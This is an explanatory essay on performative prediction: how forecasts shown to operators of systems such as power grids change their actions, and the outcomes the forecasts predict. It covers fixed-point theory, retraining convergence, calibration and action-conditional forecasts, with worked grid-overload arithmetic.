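# How AI forecasts and explanations change operators' choices, and how designers can model the response

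## How a forecast shown to an operator can make itself wrong

A decision-support system is software that informs or advises an operator, the person in charge of a power grid, a hospital ward or a sector of airspace, but leaves the decision to them. Many such systems forecast what is about to happen. The operator may act on the forecast and so change the event it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with authority would move the economy and so invalidate itself.

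Suppose a grid operator's screen shows a 60% chance that a high-voltage line will overload within two hours, meaning it will carry more current than it can without overheating. The operator reroutes some of the power through a neighbouring substation, and the line does not overload in that time. This does not show that the forecast was wrong, because the rerouting may have prevented the overload.

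This scenario is close to real practice. NESO's *Forecasting the risk of congestion* describes a project at the company that runs Britain's transmission system to give control-room engineers the probability of congestion on specific branches of the grid. One afternoon without congestion is little evidence that a 60% forecast was wrong, since even if such forecasts were perfectly calibrated, there would be no congestion four times in ten. The larger difficulty is that "60%" could mean either the risk if nobody acts or the risk after accounting for whatever the operator does in response to the forecast.

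### From data to display and back

The loop starts with data. Donnot, Guyon and colleagues report in *Introducing machine learning for power system operation support* (2017) that the French grid company RTE archives the state of its high-voltage network, more than 11,000 lines, every five minutes. A model learns from such an archive and turns the present state of the grid into a forecast, such as 0.6 for one line. Past operators helped shape the archive, but today's operator has not yet influenced the forecast. The forecast then goes into the display, which is everything on the screen: the number, its colour, the alternative actions, any recommendation and the reasons for it.

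Displaying a forecast can change the result, first by influencing the operator's choice. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes operators who follow forecasts for the next few hours in five-minute steps. When they feel that they need to solve a problem, they test remedies by hand in a simulator, guided mainly by experience. They are likely to do this for a power line shown in red before one shown in grey.

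The forecast also affects what the operator does after the first choice. Suppose two operators both leave the line alone. One has read 60% and monitors the line's loading for the next hour, while the other has read 10% and turns to a maintenance request. If the loading rises, the operator who read 60% will probably notice sooner, so the same first choice carries a different risk. Marot and colleagues also worry, by analogy with older research on automation, that persuasive recommendations could gradually lead staff to rely on the system and lose their own knowledge of the grid.

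Whether or not the line then overloads, the result goes into the archive used to train the next model. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call this an outcome feedback loop, in which a decision alters the outcome and the altered outcome returns as training data. Sometimes a forecast alters only what people record. King and Mertens discuss an example in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (2023): software predicts high crime in an area, the police send extra patrols, and the patrols record more crime there even if crime has not increased. This is less of a problem for grids, because RTE's archive receives new data every five minutes whether or not anybody is watching a given line.

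Human operators will probably stay in the loop for some time. After an October 2026 summit on AI at PJM, a large American grid company, its chief strategy officer wrote that nobody was talking about autonomous operation and that "the discretion of the operator is more important than ever" (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*).

### The overload in numbers

A few assumptions turn the scene into arithmetic. If nobody acts, the line overloads with probability 0.6. Acting cuts that risk by 80%, to 0.12. The operator acts with a probability equal to the number on the display, so a display of 0.6 leads to action six times in ten. Write *f* for the number on the display. The real risk is then

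0.6 × (1 − *f*) + 0.12 × *f* = 0.6 − 0.48*f*

and showing 0.6 produces a real risk of 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.6 = 0.312. The model was exactly right about the line left to itself, and putting its number on the screen nearly halved the risk.

A response function is a rule like this one, which gives the outcome or its probability for each forecast the system might show. This one is artificial because real operators probably ignore low forecasts and act on nearly all high ones, and because the 80% combines the effect of rerouting with that of everything the operator does afterwards. A different rule would change the 0.312, but the result would still be below 0.6 as long as the operator sometimes acts and acting helps.

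If a new model is trained on many such afternoons, 31.2% of which had overloads, and takes no account of the operator's actions, it will learn to show 0.312. Operators will then act less often, and the real risk will rise to 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.312, or about 0.45, so the new forecast is too low where the old one was too high. Economists proved in the 1950s that, under mild conditions, some forecast stays correct after people have read it, but showing the last observed rate does not reach that forecast here. If an engineer took the fall to 31% as a sign that the line had become safer and removed the warning, the risk would return to 60%.

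A forecast is self-defeating if acting on it makes it wrong, and self-fulfilling if acting on it makes it right. According to Biggs's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011), the sociologist Robert Merton named the first kind the "suicidal prophecy" in 1936 and the second the "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a bank that charges an applicant a higher interest rate because its model rates them as likely to default, and the extra cost then causes the default. They find both kinds in hospitals, where a warning may prompt treatment that prevents the predicted event, or a poor prognosis may lead staff to withdraw treatment.

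Biggs proposes testing whether a forecast is self-fulfilling by asking whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. The test works equally well for self-defeating forecasts. For the line, a different belief would have changed the outcome, since a displayed risk of 0.1 leaves a real risk of 0.552.

King and Mertens consider self-fulfilling forecasts harder to catch than self-defeating ones, because a prediction that comes true produces no error signal to prompt a search for mistakes. A self-defeating forecast produces an error signal even when the model had the risk right, and an engineer who trusts that signal will change a model that needed no correction.

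### Wrong forecasts and averted events

An averted event is a predicted event that did not happen because someone acted on the prediction. Over 1,000 afternoons with 0.6 on the display, the assumptions above give these expected counts:

| | Overload | No overload | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator acts | 72 | 528 | 600 |
| Operator does not act | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| All afternoons | 312 | 688 | 1,000 |

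If nobody had acted on the 600 afternoons in the top row, 360 of them would have ended in an overload. Assuming that rerouting never causes an overload itself, it prevented one on 288 of the 528 quiet afternoons, and the other 240 would have been quiet anyway. Both kinds of afternoon have the same entry in the archive (a forecast of 0.6, a rerouting, no overload), and nobody in the control room could tell them apart. The chance that the operator in the opening scene averted an overload is therefore 288 in 528, or about 55%.

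A forecast is wrong in the ordinary sense when it misstates the risk it was meant to estimate. If the line's risk without action had been 0.312, the model had overstated it as 0.6, and rerouting had done nothing, the archive would again show overloads on 31.2% of afternoons. An accurate model with a useful remedy would therefore get the same score as an inaccurate model with a useless one.

In the example, the 400 afternoons without action are enough to tell the two cases apart, since their overload rate would be 60% in one case and 31% in the other. This works because the operator in the example acts at random. Real operators act when they see further signs of trouble, so the afternoons they leave alone are probably safer. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes the same problem in prediction markets, where traders' bets set a public probability. When an event priced at 85% fails to happen,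 part of the miss may come from people's reaction to the price. Separating that part from plain error requires knowing what would have happened if people had not reacted, which observational data do not show.

Power grids have an advantage here because engineers can use physics to compute what would have happened if operators had not acted. Donnot and colleagues had records of every switching change in the French network, but not the reasons for the changes. So they kept the grid's wiring as it was at one moment, simulated it with the generation and demand recorded up to 24 hours later, and checked whether any line exceeded 95% of its thermal limit. If one did, some switching in between may have prevented trouble. For the first half of 2012, they found 81,476 unsafe states among the 1,163,940 they simulated, or 7%.

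The number of unsafe states is not the number of averted overloads, because the same stressed hour can turn up from several starting moments, and in only 17,587 of those states did a single recorded change bring the line back within its limit. The operators were also working from their own studies, without an AI forecast. The result is decent evidence that a grid's record hides many problems that operators' switching may have prevented, but it doesn't show how many of those problems a forecast would have prompted operators to prevent.

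### Consequences as explanations

One way to remove the ambiguity in "60%" is to use action-conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if the operator takes a stated action. For the line, the forecast risk is 0.6 if the operator leaves the grid as it is and 0.12 if the operator reroutes. Neither number depends on how likely the operator is to reroute, so reading them need not make them wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a condition under which this holds, roughly that the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. The operator's later behaviour can violate this condition. If an operator who reads 0.12 reroutes and then stops watching the line, the risk may no longer be 0.12.

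Liu and Tian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems*, show how to train a model whose forecasts depend on the action taken. They replayed each of 2,860 stressed grid states eight times in a simulator, with the same demand and initial fault, and varied only the first action, which was to do nothing, change the output of some generators, or reconnect a line. A program then used the trained model to pick the action that looked safest at each step. With the program, 12.2% of test runs ended in failure, compared with 53.3% with no action. No operator took part, so the results cover only the forecasts and a program that follows them.

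The Dutch grid company TenneT already uses a tool, GridOptions, that shows forecasts to its operators. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission company's control room. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes the display as a table with a block of rows for each switching plan, showing the heaviest line loading the plan would cause in each hour of the next day. The operator makes the final choice of plan. In the paper's example, the default plan would overload the grid for a good part of the day if any one component failed, and an alternative removes all but one of those overloads.

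Such a table is an explanation because it gives reasons for acting. It shows what each plan leads to, so an operator can see why they should prefer the alternative. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe this as giving evidence for and against a range of options, whereas an operator can only accept or reject an ordinary recommendation.

Most work on explainable AI explains why a model produced an output, not how showing that output to an operator can change the outcome. *Human-Centered AI for Safe Shuttle Car Routing in Underground Room-and-Pillar Coal Mines* (2026) uses SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs, to show operators which routing parameters a recommendation relied on. *Identifying drivers and mitigators for congestion and redispatch* (2023) looks for factors associated with congestion in Germany, and models only the national total because the public data do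 not show which line was congested.

An account of inputs might show the grid operator that high wind output contributed most to the 0.6. This helps the operator judge whether to believe the number, for instance if they know that the wind forecast is out of date, but it does not show what rerouting would achieve. An account of inputs can be faithful to a model whose forecast is badly wrong, so it does not guarantee that a table of consequences is correct. The table can also be correct even if nobody understands how the model produced it. Both explanations are part of the display and can change what the operator does.

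### Accuracy, decisions and outcomes

In the overload example, a less accurate forecast leads to fewer overloads, although designers often write as if the accurate forecasts, good decisions and good outcomes they want always occur together. When the display shows a risk of 0.6, the actual risk is 0.312, an error of 0.288. When it shows 1.0, the operator always acts and the actual risk falls to 0.12, so the error grows to 0.88 while overloads fall by more than half. If avoiding overloads were all that mattered, the best display would be a permanent 100%. It would not stay the best for long, because operators would presumably stop believing it once they saw that about seven in eight of the predicted overloads never happened.

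Rerouting also costs money. It lowers the chance of an overload by 48 percentage points, so it is worth doing when it costs less than 48% of what an overload costs. Switching at a substation will often be cheap enough. Redispatch, in which the grid company pays power plants to change their output, may not be, and then the operator should leave the line alone and accept a 60% chance of an overload. The 2026 conference programme *Wind & Solar Track* includes a forecasting method for a network in north-west Germany. The method's stated purpose is to let operators weigh preventive redispatch against an overload risk they can accept.

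A good decision can therefore end badly. On 72 of the 1,000 afternoons, the operator acts and the line still overloads. On another 160, the operator takes the risk of doing nothing and the line does not overload. Marot and colleagues list outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result, among the errors that an assistant for grid operators should counter. A training archive that records only results has the same bias.

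Accuracy can also rise without the model improving. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, in which a model fits the world as it is, from steering, in which its predictions push people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), a fixed prediction rule became more accurate over five rounds because the participants changed their choices. A rising accuracy score in a control room could result from either learning or steering.

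No single kind of study covers the whole loop from forecast to operator's response to outcome. Theory can work out the outcome of any assumed response, as the arithmetic above does, but it cannot establish how operators will respond. That takes experiments, which can vary the display at random and record what people choose. Biggs regards experiments as the strongest proof that a belief changed an outcome, though he doubts how far their results carry over to real settings. Simulators can replay one afternoon under every action, but they usually replace the operator with a program or a fixed rule. Operating records cover real operators under real pressure, but for each afternoon they contain only the course of events that took place.

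## Theory: forecasts that stay correct after people read them

Oskar Morgenstern thought the problem had no solution. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, his 1928 thesis separated natural events, which a forecast cannot affect, from social events, which involve people who read the forecast and respond. On this view, better statistics could not keep a forecast of a social event from becoming wrong when people respond to it. What happens on an unattended power line is a natural event, but Morgenstern's objection applies once an operator watches the line on a display and can reroute the power.

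Two replies appeared in 1954. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, distinguished a private prediction, which the forecaster keeps secret, from a public one. They asked whether a public prediction can change events and still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same about elections, where a published poll may draw voters to the leading candidate (the bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (the underdog effect). All three answered that a correct public forecast exists as long as the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds continuously to the forecast, meaning a small change in the published number never makes the outcome jump. According to *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023), Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social forecasting is getting the private prediction right.

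Economists later disagreed about how widely the result applies. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a whole economy trading under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct alternative. A display that shows one number for one line is probably closer to the 1954 setting than to Jordan's economy, so the original argument is worth following in detail.

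### Where the curve crosses the diagonal

The response function can be drawn as a curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge. The horizontal axis is the number on the display, and the vertical axis is the real risk after the operator has read it. Both run from 0 to 1. On the diagonal that rises from the bottom left corner, the displayed number equals the real risk. A forecast where the curve meets this diagonal is self-consistent, meaning that it is still correct after people have read it and reacted.

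Risk cannot be below 0 or above 1, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal when the display shows 0 and ends on or below it when the display shows 1. If *R* is continuous, the curve must touch the diagonal somewhere, which means that *R*(*p*) = *p* for some *p* from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion for a display with many numbers, such as a risk for each of twenty lines.

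In the overload example, the response function is the straight line 0.6 − 0.48*p*. Its value is 0.6 if the operator never reroutes and 0.12 if the operator always does. In the sketch, "o" marks the response function, "/" marks the diagonal and "X" marks where they cross.

```
real risk
1.0 |                                       /
0.9 |                                   /
0.8 |                               /
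0.7 |                           /
0.6 o                       /
0.5 |       o           /
0.4 |               X
0.3 |           /            o
0.2 |       /                        o
0.1 |   /                                   o
0.0 +----------------------------------------
    0                  0.5                  1
               number on the display
```

At the crossing, *p* = 0.6 − 0.48*p*, so 1.48*p* = 0.6 and *p* is about 0.405. If the display shows 0.405, the operator reroutes on 40.5% of afternoons, and the line overloads on 0.6 × 0.595 + 0.12 × 0.405, or about 40.5%, of them. Morgenstern's objection fails here because the forecast is still correct after people read it and act on it.

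However, displaying the correct, self-consistent forecast leads to more overloads than displaying 0.6, which is wrong once the operator has read it. Over 1,000 afternoons, there are 405 overloads with the correct forecast and 312 with 0.6. The correct forecast is lower, so the operator acts less often.

### An operator with a threshold

The pencil argument fails if the curve has a gap. Suppose the operator reroutes only when the display exceeds 0.5. The real risk is then 0.6 for every displayed number up to 0.5 and 0.12 for every number above 0.5. The curve is above the diagonal up to 0.5, then jumps below it and stays there. It never touches the diagonal, so no displayed number is correct.

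If an engineer keeps replacing the forecast with the last observed overload rate, the forecast never settles. When the display shows 0.6, the operator acts every time, and overloads fall to 12%. The engineer then enters 0.12, the operator stops acting, and overloads return to 60%. The display keeps alternating between these two values even though the line, the remedy and the operator's habits have not changed.

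Real operators probably fall somewhere between one who acts only when the forecast crosses a threshold and one who acts in exact proportion to it. A display that turns a line red at a fixed level may make them behave more like the first.

### From a single number to a model

The 1954 argument concerns one published number. A forecasting model produces many numbers from many inputs, and engineers judge it by its average error. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extended the argument to such models and founded the present field.

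Their central device is the distribution map, a rule that gives, for each model a designer might put into use, the cases and outcomes that would then occur. Write θ for the model's settings and *D*(θ) for the data that follow from using it. The performative risk of the model is its average error on its own data:

PR(θ) = the average of loss(*z*; θ) over cases *z* drawn from *D*(θ)

"Risk" here means average error, as in statistics, not the chance of an overload. The settings θ appear twice because changing them changes both the model's forecasts and the data that engineers use to score those forecasts.

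A model can therefore be best in two senses. A model is performatively stable if, on the data produced by its use, no other model would have a lower error, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower error when each is scored on the data that its own use would produce.

The overload example, with its original proportional operator, shows the difference. Suppose the simplest possible model always shows the same number *p* and is scored by squared error, with an overload counted as 1 and no overload as 0. The stable forecast is 0.405. The expected squared error of showing *p* is 0.6 − 1.68*p* + 1.96*p*², which is lowest at about 0.429. Showing 0.429 produces a real risk of 0.394, so the optimal forecast is wrong by more than three percentage points. It still scores slightly better, 0.2400 against 0.2411, because it steers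 the operator to act more often, which moves the real risk further from 50%, where outcomes are hardest to predict.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together if the data change little in response to the model and the loss is well behaved. In the overload example, their bound allows a gap of 0.48, about twenty times the actual gap, so a designer could not rely on it much.

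A stable model is easy to recognise. An engineer collects data with the model running, fits the best model to those data, and checks that it is the same model. Confirming that a model is optimal is much harder, because those data generally don't show how any other model would perform in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. With 0.405 on the display, the archive records overloads on 40.5% of afternoons, so the forecast looks perfect. An engineer couldn't tell from the overload rate alone that showing 0.6 would have prevented another 93 overloads in every 1,000 afternoons.

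### When retraining settles down

Many engineers already handle changing data by retraining, which means repeatedly fitting a new model to the latest data and deploying it. With the proportional operator, replacing the forecast with the last observed rate each time gives 0.6, 0.312, 0.450, 0.384, 0.416, 0.400 and so on. The first update overshoots the self-consistent forecast of 0.405, but each error is 48% as large as the one before and has the opposite sign. After five updates, the displayed forecast is within half a percentage point of 0.405.

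Perdomo and colleagues give a general condition for this. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the sensitivity, the most the data can shift per unit change in the model's settings. The size of a shift depends on how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn the old distribution into the new one. For the overload line, ε is 0.48, the steepness of the response function.

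The other two terms describe the loss. Strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature the loss has anywhere. When γ is high, one model is clearly best, and a modest change in the data cannot move the best model far. Smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model's settings change. When β is low, a change in the data has only a small effect on the model. For squared error both are 2 and their ratio is 1, so retraining converges whenever the slope of the response function stays between −1 and 1. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.48 for the overload line.

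If any of the three assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. The paper gives an example, much like the threshold operator, in which the response has a jump and the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The optimal forecast in that example is a constant 0.5, although the outcome is always 0 or 1.

Retraining can also miss a self-consistent forecast that does exist. Suppose the operator never acts on numbers up to 0.3, always acts from 0.5 upwards, and acts steadily more often in between. This curve has no gap, so the 1954 theorem guarantees a self-consistent forecast, which lies at about 0.388, where the curve crosses the diagonal. But the curve's steepness between 0.3 and 0.5 is 2.4, far above the limit of 1. An engineer who starts at 0.40, close to the right answer, gets 0.36, then 0.456, then 0.226, and after that the forecasts alternate between 0.6 and 0.12 indefinitely.

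Smaller steps would let the display settle in this case. If the engineer moves it only a quarter of the way towards each newly observed rate, it goes from 0.6 to 0.48, 0.402 and 0.390, and settles at 0.388. This works because the response is self-defeating, so whenever the display overshoots, the next observed rate moves it back. If a forecast is strongly self-fulfilling, so that raising the displayed rate raises the observed rate by more than the same amount (a slope above 1), smaller steps only slow the display's drift away from the value that would stay correct.

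Perdomo and colleagues also tested retraining in a simulation of a bank, using records of 18,357 people and a formula for how loan applicants adjust their finances in response to a scoring model. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly but failed to settle when they reacted strongly. This agrees with the theorem, but the formula set the applicants' reactions, so the simulation cannot measure how strongly real applicants react.

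### Correct forecasts that carry no information

The condition on steepness excludes every threshold rule, and such rules are common. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success falls below a fixed level. The paper also shows that forecasts can be calibrated even if outcomes do not respond continuously to them. Calibration means, for example, that the event happens in 40% of the cases where the forecast was 40%. Perdomo proves that a program can always find forecasts that match outcomes on average, both overall and within many chosen groups of cases, however the outcomes respond to the forecasts. The proof assumes only that outcomes lie within fixed limits and that forecasts do not affect the inputs.

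Before each forecast, the program adds up its past errors, giving more weight to cases that resemble the present one and to displayed numbers close to the one it is considering. It then picks a number at which the weighted errors cancel. If no such number exists, it picks 0 or 1, depending on the direction of the errors. After many rounds, it stores the forecasting rules it has used and draws one at random for each new case. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as many. For many kinds of check, this is about as fast as learning from data that the forecasts do not affect.

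The random draw matters because no fixed number can be right with a threshold operator. Suppose the display shows 0.50 on about 80% of afternoons and 0.51 on the rest, chosen at random. The operator ignores 0.50 and acts on 0.51. The average forecast and the overload rate are both 0.502. But the real risk is 0.6 on the afternoons with 0.50 and 0.12 on those with 0.51, so an analyst who sorted the archive by exact forecast would find both numbers wrong. The forecasts pass only checks that treat nearly equal numbers as nearly the same. The line also overloads on about half of all afternoons, while a constant forecast of 0.6, though incorrect, would have kept overloads to 12%.

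Perdomo gives a starker example of why correctness is not enough. Suppose an event happens with probability *p* + 0.01 if the forecast *p* is at most 0.5, and *p* − 0.01 if it is higher. No single forecast is correct, because the event's probability always differs from it by one percentage point. A random mixture of 0.5 and a number just above it is calibrated on average, but the event then happens about half the time. The forecast is always close to 50% and explains none of the variation in outcomes, so readers can't tell in which cases the event will happen. Its squared error is about 1/4, the highest possible in this example. A forecast of 0 makes the event happen 1% of the time and a forecast of 1 makes it happen 99% of the time, and either has a squared error of only 0.01.

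The example also shows a weakness in using accuracy as the goal. Forecasts of 0 and 1 score equally well, even though issuing a 0 leads to almost no events and issuing a 1 makes the event happen almost every time. If the event were an overload, a grid company would care a great deal about which forecast its system issued. The same problem arises when a response function crosses the diagonal several times, because the forecasts at all the crossings are equally correct and the designer needs another criterion to choose among them.

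### What a designer would have to know

Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem guarantees that a self-consistent forecast exists, but the forecaster must know the response function to calculate it. Palacio-Vera points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, so a correct public forecast might exist without anyone ever finding it. Small errors in a forecast may also do harm. Palacio-Vera cites a 1964 extension by Rothschild, a model of farm prices in which the price settles if the public forecast is perfect and otherwise never does.

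Palacio-Vera's own model gives a more hopeful result. In it, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, while "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. Everyone revises their expectations after an error. If there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible even when the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it, provided that a correct private forecast is possible. But this result depends on having a very large number of people, each with a negligible effect on the outcome, whereas a control room has only a handful of operators, each of whom can affect it.

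Continuity can also fail when there are few operators. If a great many operators had thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average response would be the straight line in the overload example. A team of four who share the afternoons equally and act on forecasts above 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would respond in steps. At a displayed forecast of 0.40, only the first operator acts, and the overload rate is 48%. At anything slightly higher, the second acts too, and the rate falls to 36%. The rate drops from above the forecast to below it without ever equalling it, so this team has no self-consistent forecast. If the second operator's threshold were 0.35, the team would have one, at 0.36. Whether a correct forecast exists can thus depend on one operator's habit, which that operator may be unable to describe and may change after a bad afternoon.

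Measuring the response instead is difficult, and Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, know of no work that has collected a distribution map from real deployments. If a model always shows the same number in the same situation, its designer can't observe what a different number would have done. To learn that, the designer must vary the display on purpose, which in a control room means sometimes showing operators a number that the designer does not believe. Kehrenberg and colleagues also consider repeated retraining practical only where samples are easy to collect, as in a simulator. For one power line, estimating an overload rate near 40% to within five percentage points takes about 370 independent afternoons at the same displayed number. That is roughly a year for each round of retraining, and the well-behaved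 example needed five rounds.

Operators are unlikely to stay the same for five years. The basic framework assumes that a given model always produces the same data, whatever people saw before. However, an operator may discount a warning if nothing happened after the last several. Researchers have extended the framework so that people's response depends on the past, and retraining can still converge under stronger conditions. But when people adapt slowly and the data must come from real use, Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no way to get a good model without an impractically long wait.

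The simplest setting in their survey is outcome performativity, in which a forecast changes the outcome of its own case but does not affect the inputs or any other case. Perdomo's theorem uses the same setting. A forecast for a single line nearly fits it if the inputs are readings taken before the operator saw the display. Forecasts for the whole grid do not fit, because rerouting power from one line adds load to its neighbours, and an operator busy with one warning has less attention for the rest.

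Researchers also dispute whether a self-consistent forecast is the right target. Fybish and Susnjak, who reviewed 84 works, describe two positions set out by the philosopher Donal Khosrowi. On the mitigation view, designers should model people's responses and correct the forecast for them. On the appraisal view, a forecast's influence can be good and designers may use it. Khosrowi is satisfied with neither view, because mitigation may discard benefits and appraisal may let values shape a model until it loses credibility. The overload example supports both objections. Correcting the forecast from 0.6 to 0.405 would allow 93 overloads that the uncorrected forecast would have prevented, and inflating the displayed forecast to prevent more overloads would soon lose the operator's trust.

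*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) rejects the search for an equilibrium. It treats the influence of predictions as a basic condition of all applied machine learning and calls for institutions to engage with it continuously. For a small team whose habits keep shifting, this seems closer to the truth than a fixed point calculated once. But someone must still decide what the screen will show tomorrow, and even a rough response function is better than none for making that decision.

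The designer of a grid display has an advantage over the economists of 1954. Engineers can estimate the risks with and without rerouting largely from physics, so they need to observe operators mainly to learn how often operators reroute at each displayed number. If the forecast gives a separate risk for each action, even those observations may be unnecessary.

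## Theory: a separate forecast for each possible action

An action-conditional forecast gives a separate risk for each possible action, such as 60% if the operator leaves the line alone and 12% after rerouting, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess what the operator will do. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Philip Boeken, Onno Zoeter and Joris Mooij work out when such forecasts stay correct after people have read them.

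The main example is an epidemic in which any forecast that could be published would be wrong. Policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. If the published chance is 50% or lower, they do not act and the outbreak is certain, so the forecast should have been 100%. If the published chance is higher, distancing prevents the outbreak, so the forecast should have been 0%.

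Now suppose the forecaster publishes two probabilities of an outbreak, 100% without distancing and 0% with it. The policymakers choose distancing, no outbreak follows, and both numbers are right. Publishing them influenced which action the policymakers chose, but not what either action would lead to. The United Nations' climate panel makes this kind of forecast when it projects temperatures under several pollution scenarios without predicting which will occur.

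Forecasters can also limit the problem by forecasting only a short time ahead. Boeken and colleagues mention a project that forecast Covid-19 cases in Germany and Poland over periods too brief for new public health measures to make much difference. This would not help with a power line, because operators can reroute power within minutes.

### The conditions behind the result

The central idea is forecast-invariance. Write *F* for the forecast, *A* for the action and *Y* for the outcome. The outcome is forecast-invariant, given the action, if

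P(*Y* | *A*, do(*F*)) = P(*Y* | *A*)

Here do(*F*) means that someone sets the forecast to a chosen value, as in an experiment. The equation means that once the action is known, the chance of an overload is the same whatever the display showed. Each action then has exactly one correct forecast, and the forecaster can find it without knowing the response function.

The equation holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and nothing outside the forecast influences both the action and the outcome. The second condition matters because a display can change which action operators take on which afternoons, even if it has no other effect.

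Boeken and colleagues also prove a converse. If a designer knows only which things may influence which, and the forecast can affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the action, a correct forecast is not guaranteed to exist. Their proof constructs a case in which none does. In a control-room version of that case, staff who see a 100% risk beside any option become alarmed and prevent the overload, whichever option they chose. If they see no 100%, they relax and the line overloads. A displayed 100% is wrong because the overload is prevented, and lower numbers are wrong because the overload is certain. Real staff don't react so extremely, and a real system with such a bypass may still have a correct forecast, but the designer can't guarantee it from this knowledge alone.

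When the conditions hold, conditional forecasts make retraining much easier. With a single forecast, an operator who acted above a threshold made the display alternate between 60% and 12% forever. Conditional forecasts show those two numbers as separate entries, and both are right. The paper proves that, with a suitable model and plenty of data, one round of fitting is enough as long as operators sometimes take each action whatever the display shows. Further retraining then leaves the forecasts unchanged.

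### Forecasts for actions nobody takes

That last proviso matters because we can only check a forecast for an action against data if someone takes that action. Boeken and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of correctness. A conditional forecast is observationally correct if it is right for every action that people might take after seeing it, and counterfactually correct if it is right for every action that they would never take after seeing it. A fully correct forecast is both.

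In the epidemic example, suppose the forecaster publishes a 70% chance of an outbreak without distancing, when the true chance is 100%. The policymakers still choose distancing, and no outbreak follows. The pair of forecasts is observationally correct but counterfactually wrong, and data from this policy will never reveal the error. The error does no harm here because distancing is the better choice at either probability.

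A wrong forecast for an unused plan can do harm on a grid. Suppose a display shows a 15% risk for a switching plan whose real risk is 4%, and correctly shows 9% for a rival plan. An operator who always picks the lower number never uses the safer plan, so the records never contain a result that could reveal the error. The forecasts for the plan in use pass every check. A forecaster paid for accuracy may even gain from such an error.

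Grid companies can partly avoid this problem because they can later simulate the plan they didn't choose, using the generation and demand that actually occurred. Viebahn and colleagues, who built the GridOptions tool at TenneT, propose re-evaluating its plans this way, mainly because day-ahead data usually contain errors. Without a trustworthy simulator, an operator would occasionally have to choose an option that looks worse on the screen to find out how it performs.

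### One option, two ways of carrying it out

Forecast-invariance is most likely to fail in a control room because of follow-up behaviour. Imagine that rerouting leaves a neighbouring line close to its limit. The risk of an overload there is 5% if the operator watches the line closely and 12% if not. Before the company had a forecasting tool, operators relaxed after rerouting 20% of the time. (All of these figures are invented.) The archive therefore shows a risk of

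0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 12% = 6.4%

A model that learns from this archive will show 6.4%, which is right about the past. But suppose the display marks the option as low-risk, and 70% of operators now relax after choosing it. The real risk becomes

0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 12% = 9.9%

Over 1,000 uses, the company should expect 99 overloads instead of 64. The operators took the listed action, and rerouting had the same physical effect as before, but the low number changed how they behaved afterwards.

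An error of 3.5 percentage points is enough to reverse a choice. If another option carries an 8% risk regardless of how closely anyone watches, the display favours rerouting because it shows rerouting's risk as 6.4%, even though rerouting is now more dangerous.

Retraining on the new archive would raise the displayed risk to 9.9%, which would presumably make operators more careful and the forecast wrong again. The single forecast had the same problem on a larger scale. If the share of operators who relax falls by ten percentage points for each extra point of displayed risk, the self-consistent forecast is about 8.5%. The error is limited because the real risk stays between 5% and 12% however operators react to the display, whereas the risks with and without rerouting for the original line were 48 points apart. Conditioning on the main action has removed most of the uncertainty about the operator's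 response, and what remains depends on how much the follow-up affects the risk.

The designer can also list the follow-up as part of the option, showing 5% for rerouting with close watching and 12% for rerouting without it. The theorem by Boeken and colleagues allows this because an "action" can consist of several things the operator does. Neither forecast then depends on how many operators watch the line closely. Unlike a single self-consistent forecast of 8.5%, the two forecasts also let the operator see that rerouting is the best option on the list if somebody watches the line, and worse than the 8% alternative if nobody does.

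To estimate the two risks, however, the company needs to know which past operators were watching the line. Grid archives record switching, but a model cannot infer from them whether an operator was watching. The operator also chooses before watching the line, and may intend to watch it but then take a phone call. An alarm that sounds when the line reaches a fixed loading might help more than a better forecast, because the follow-up would depend less on what the operator read an hour earlier.

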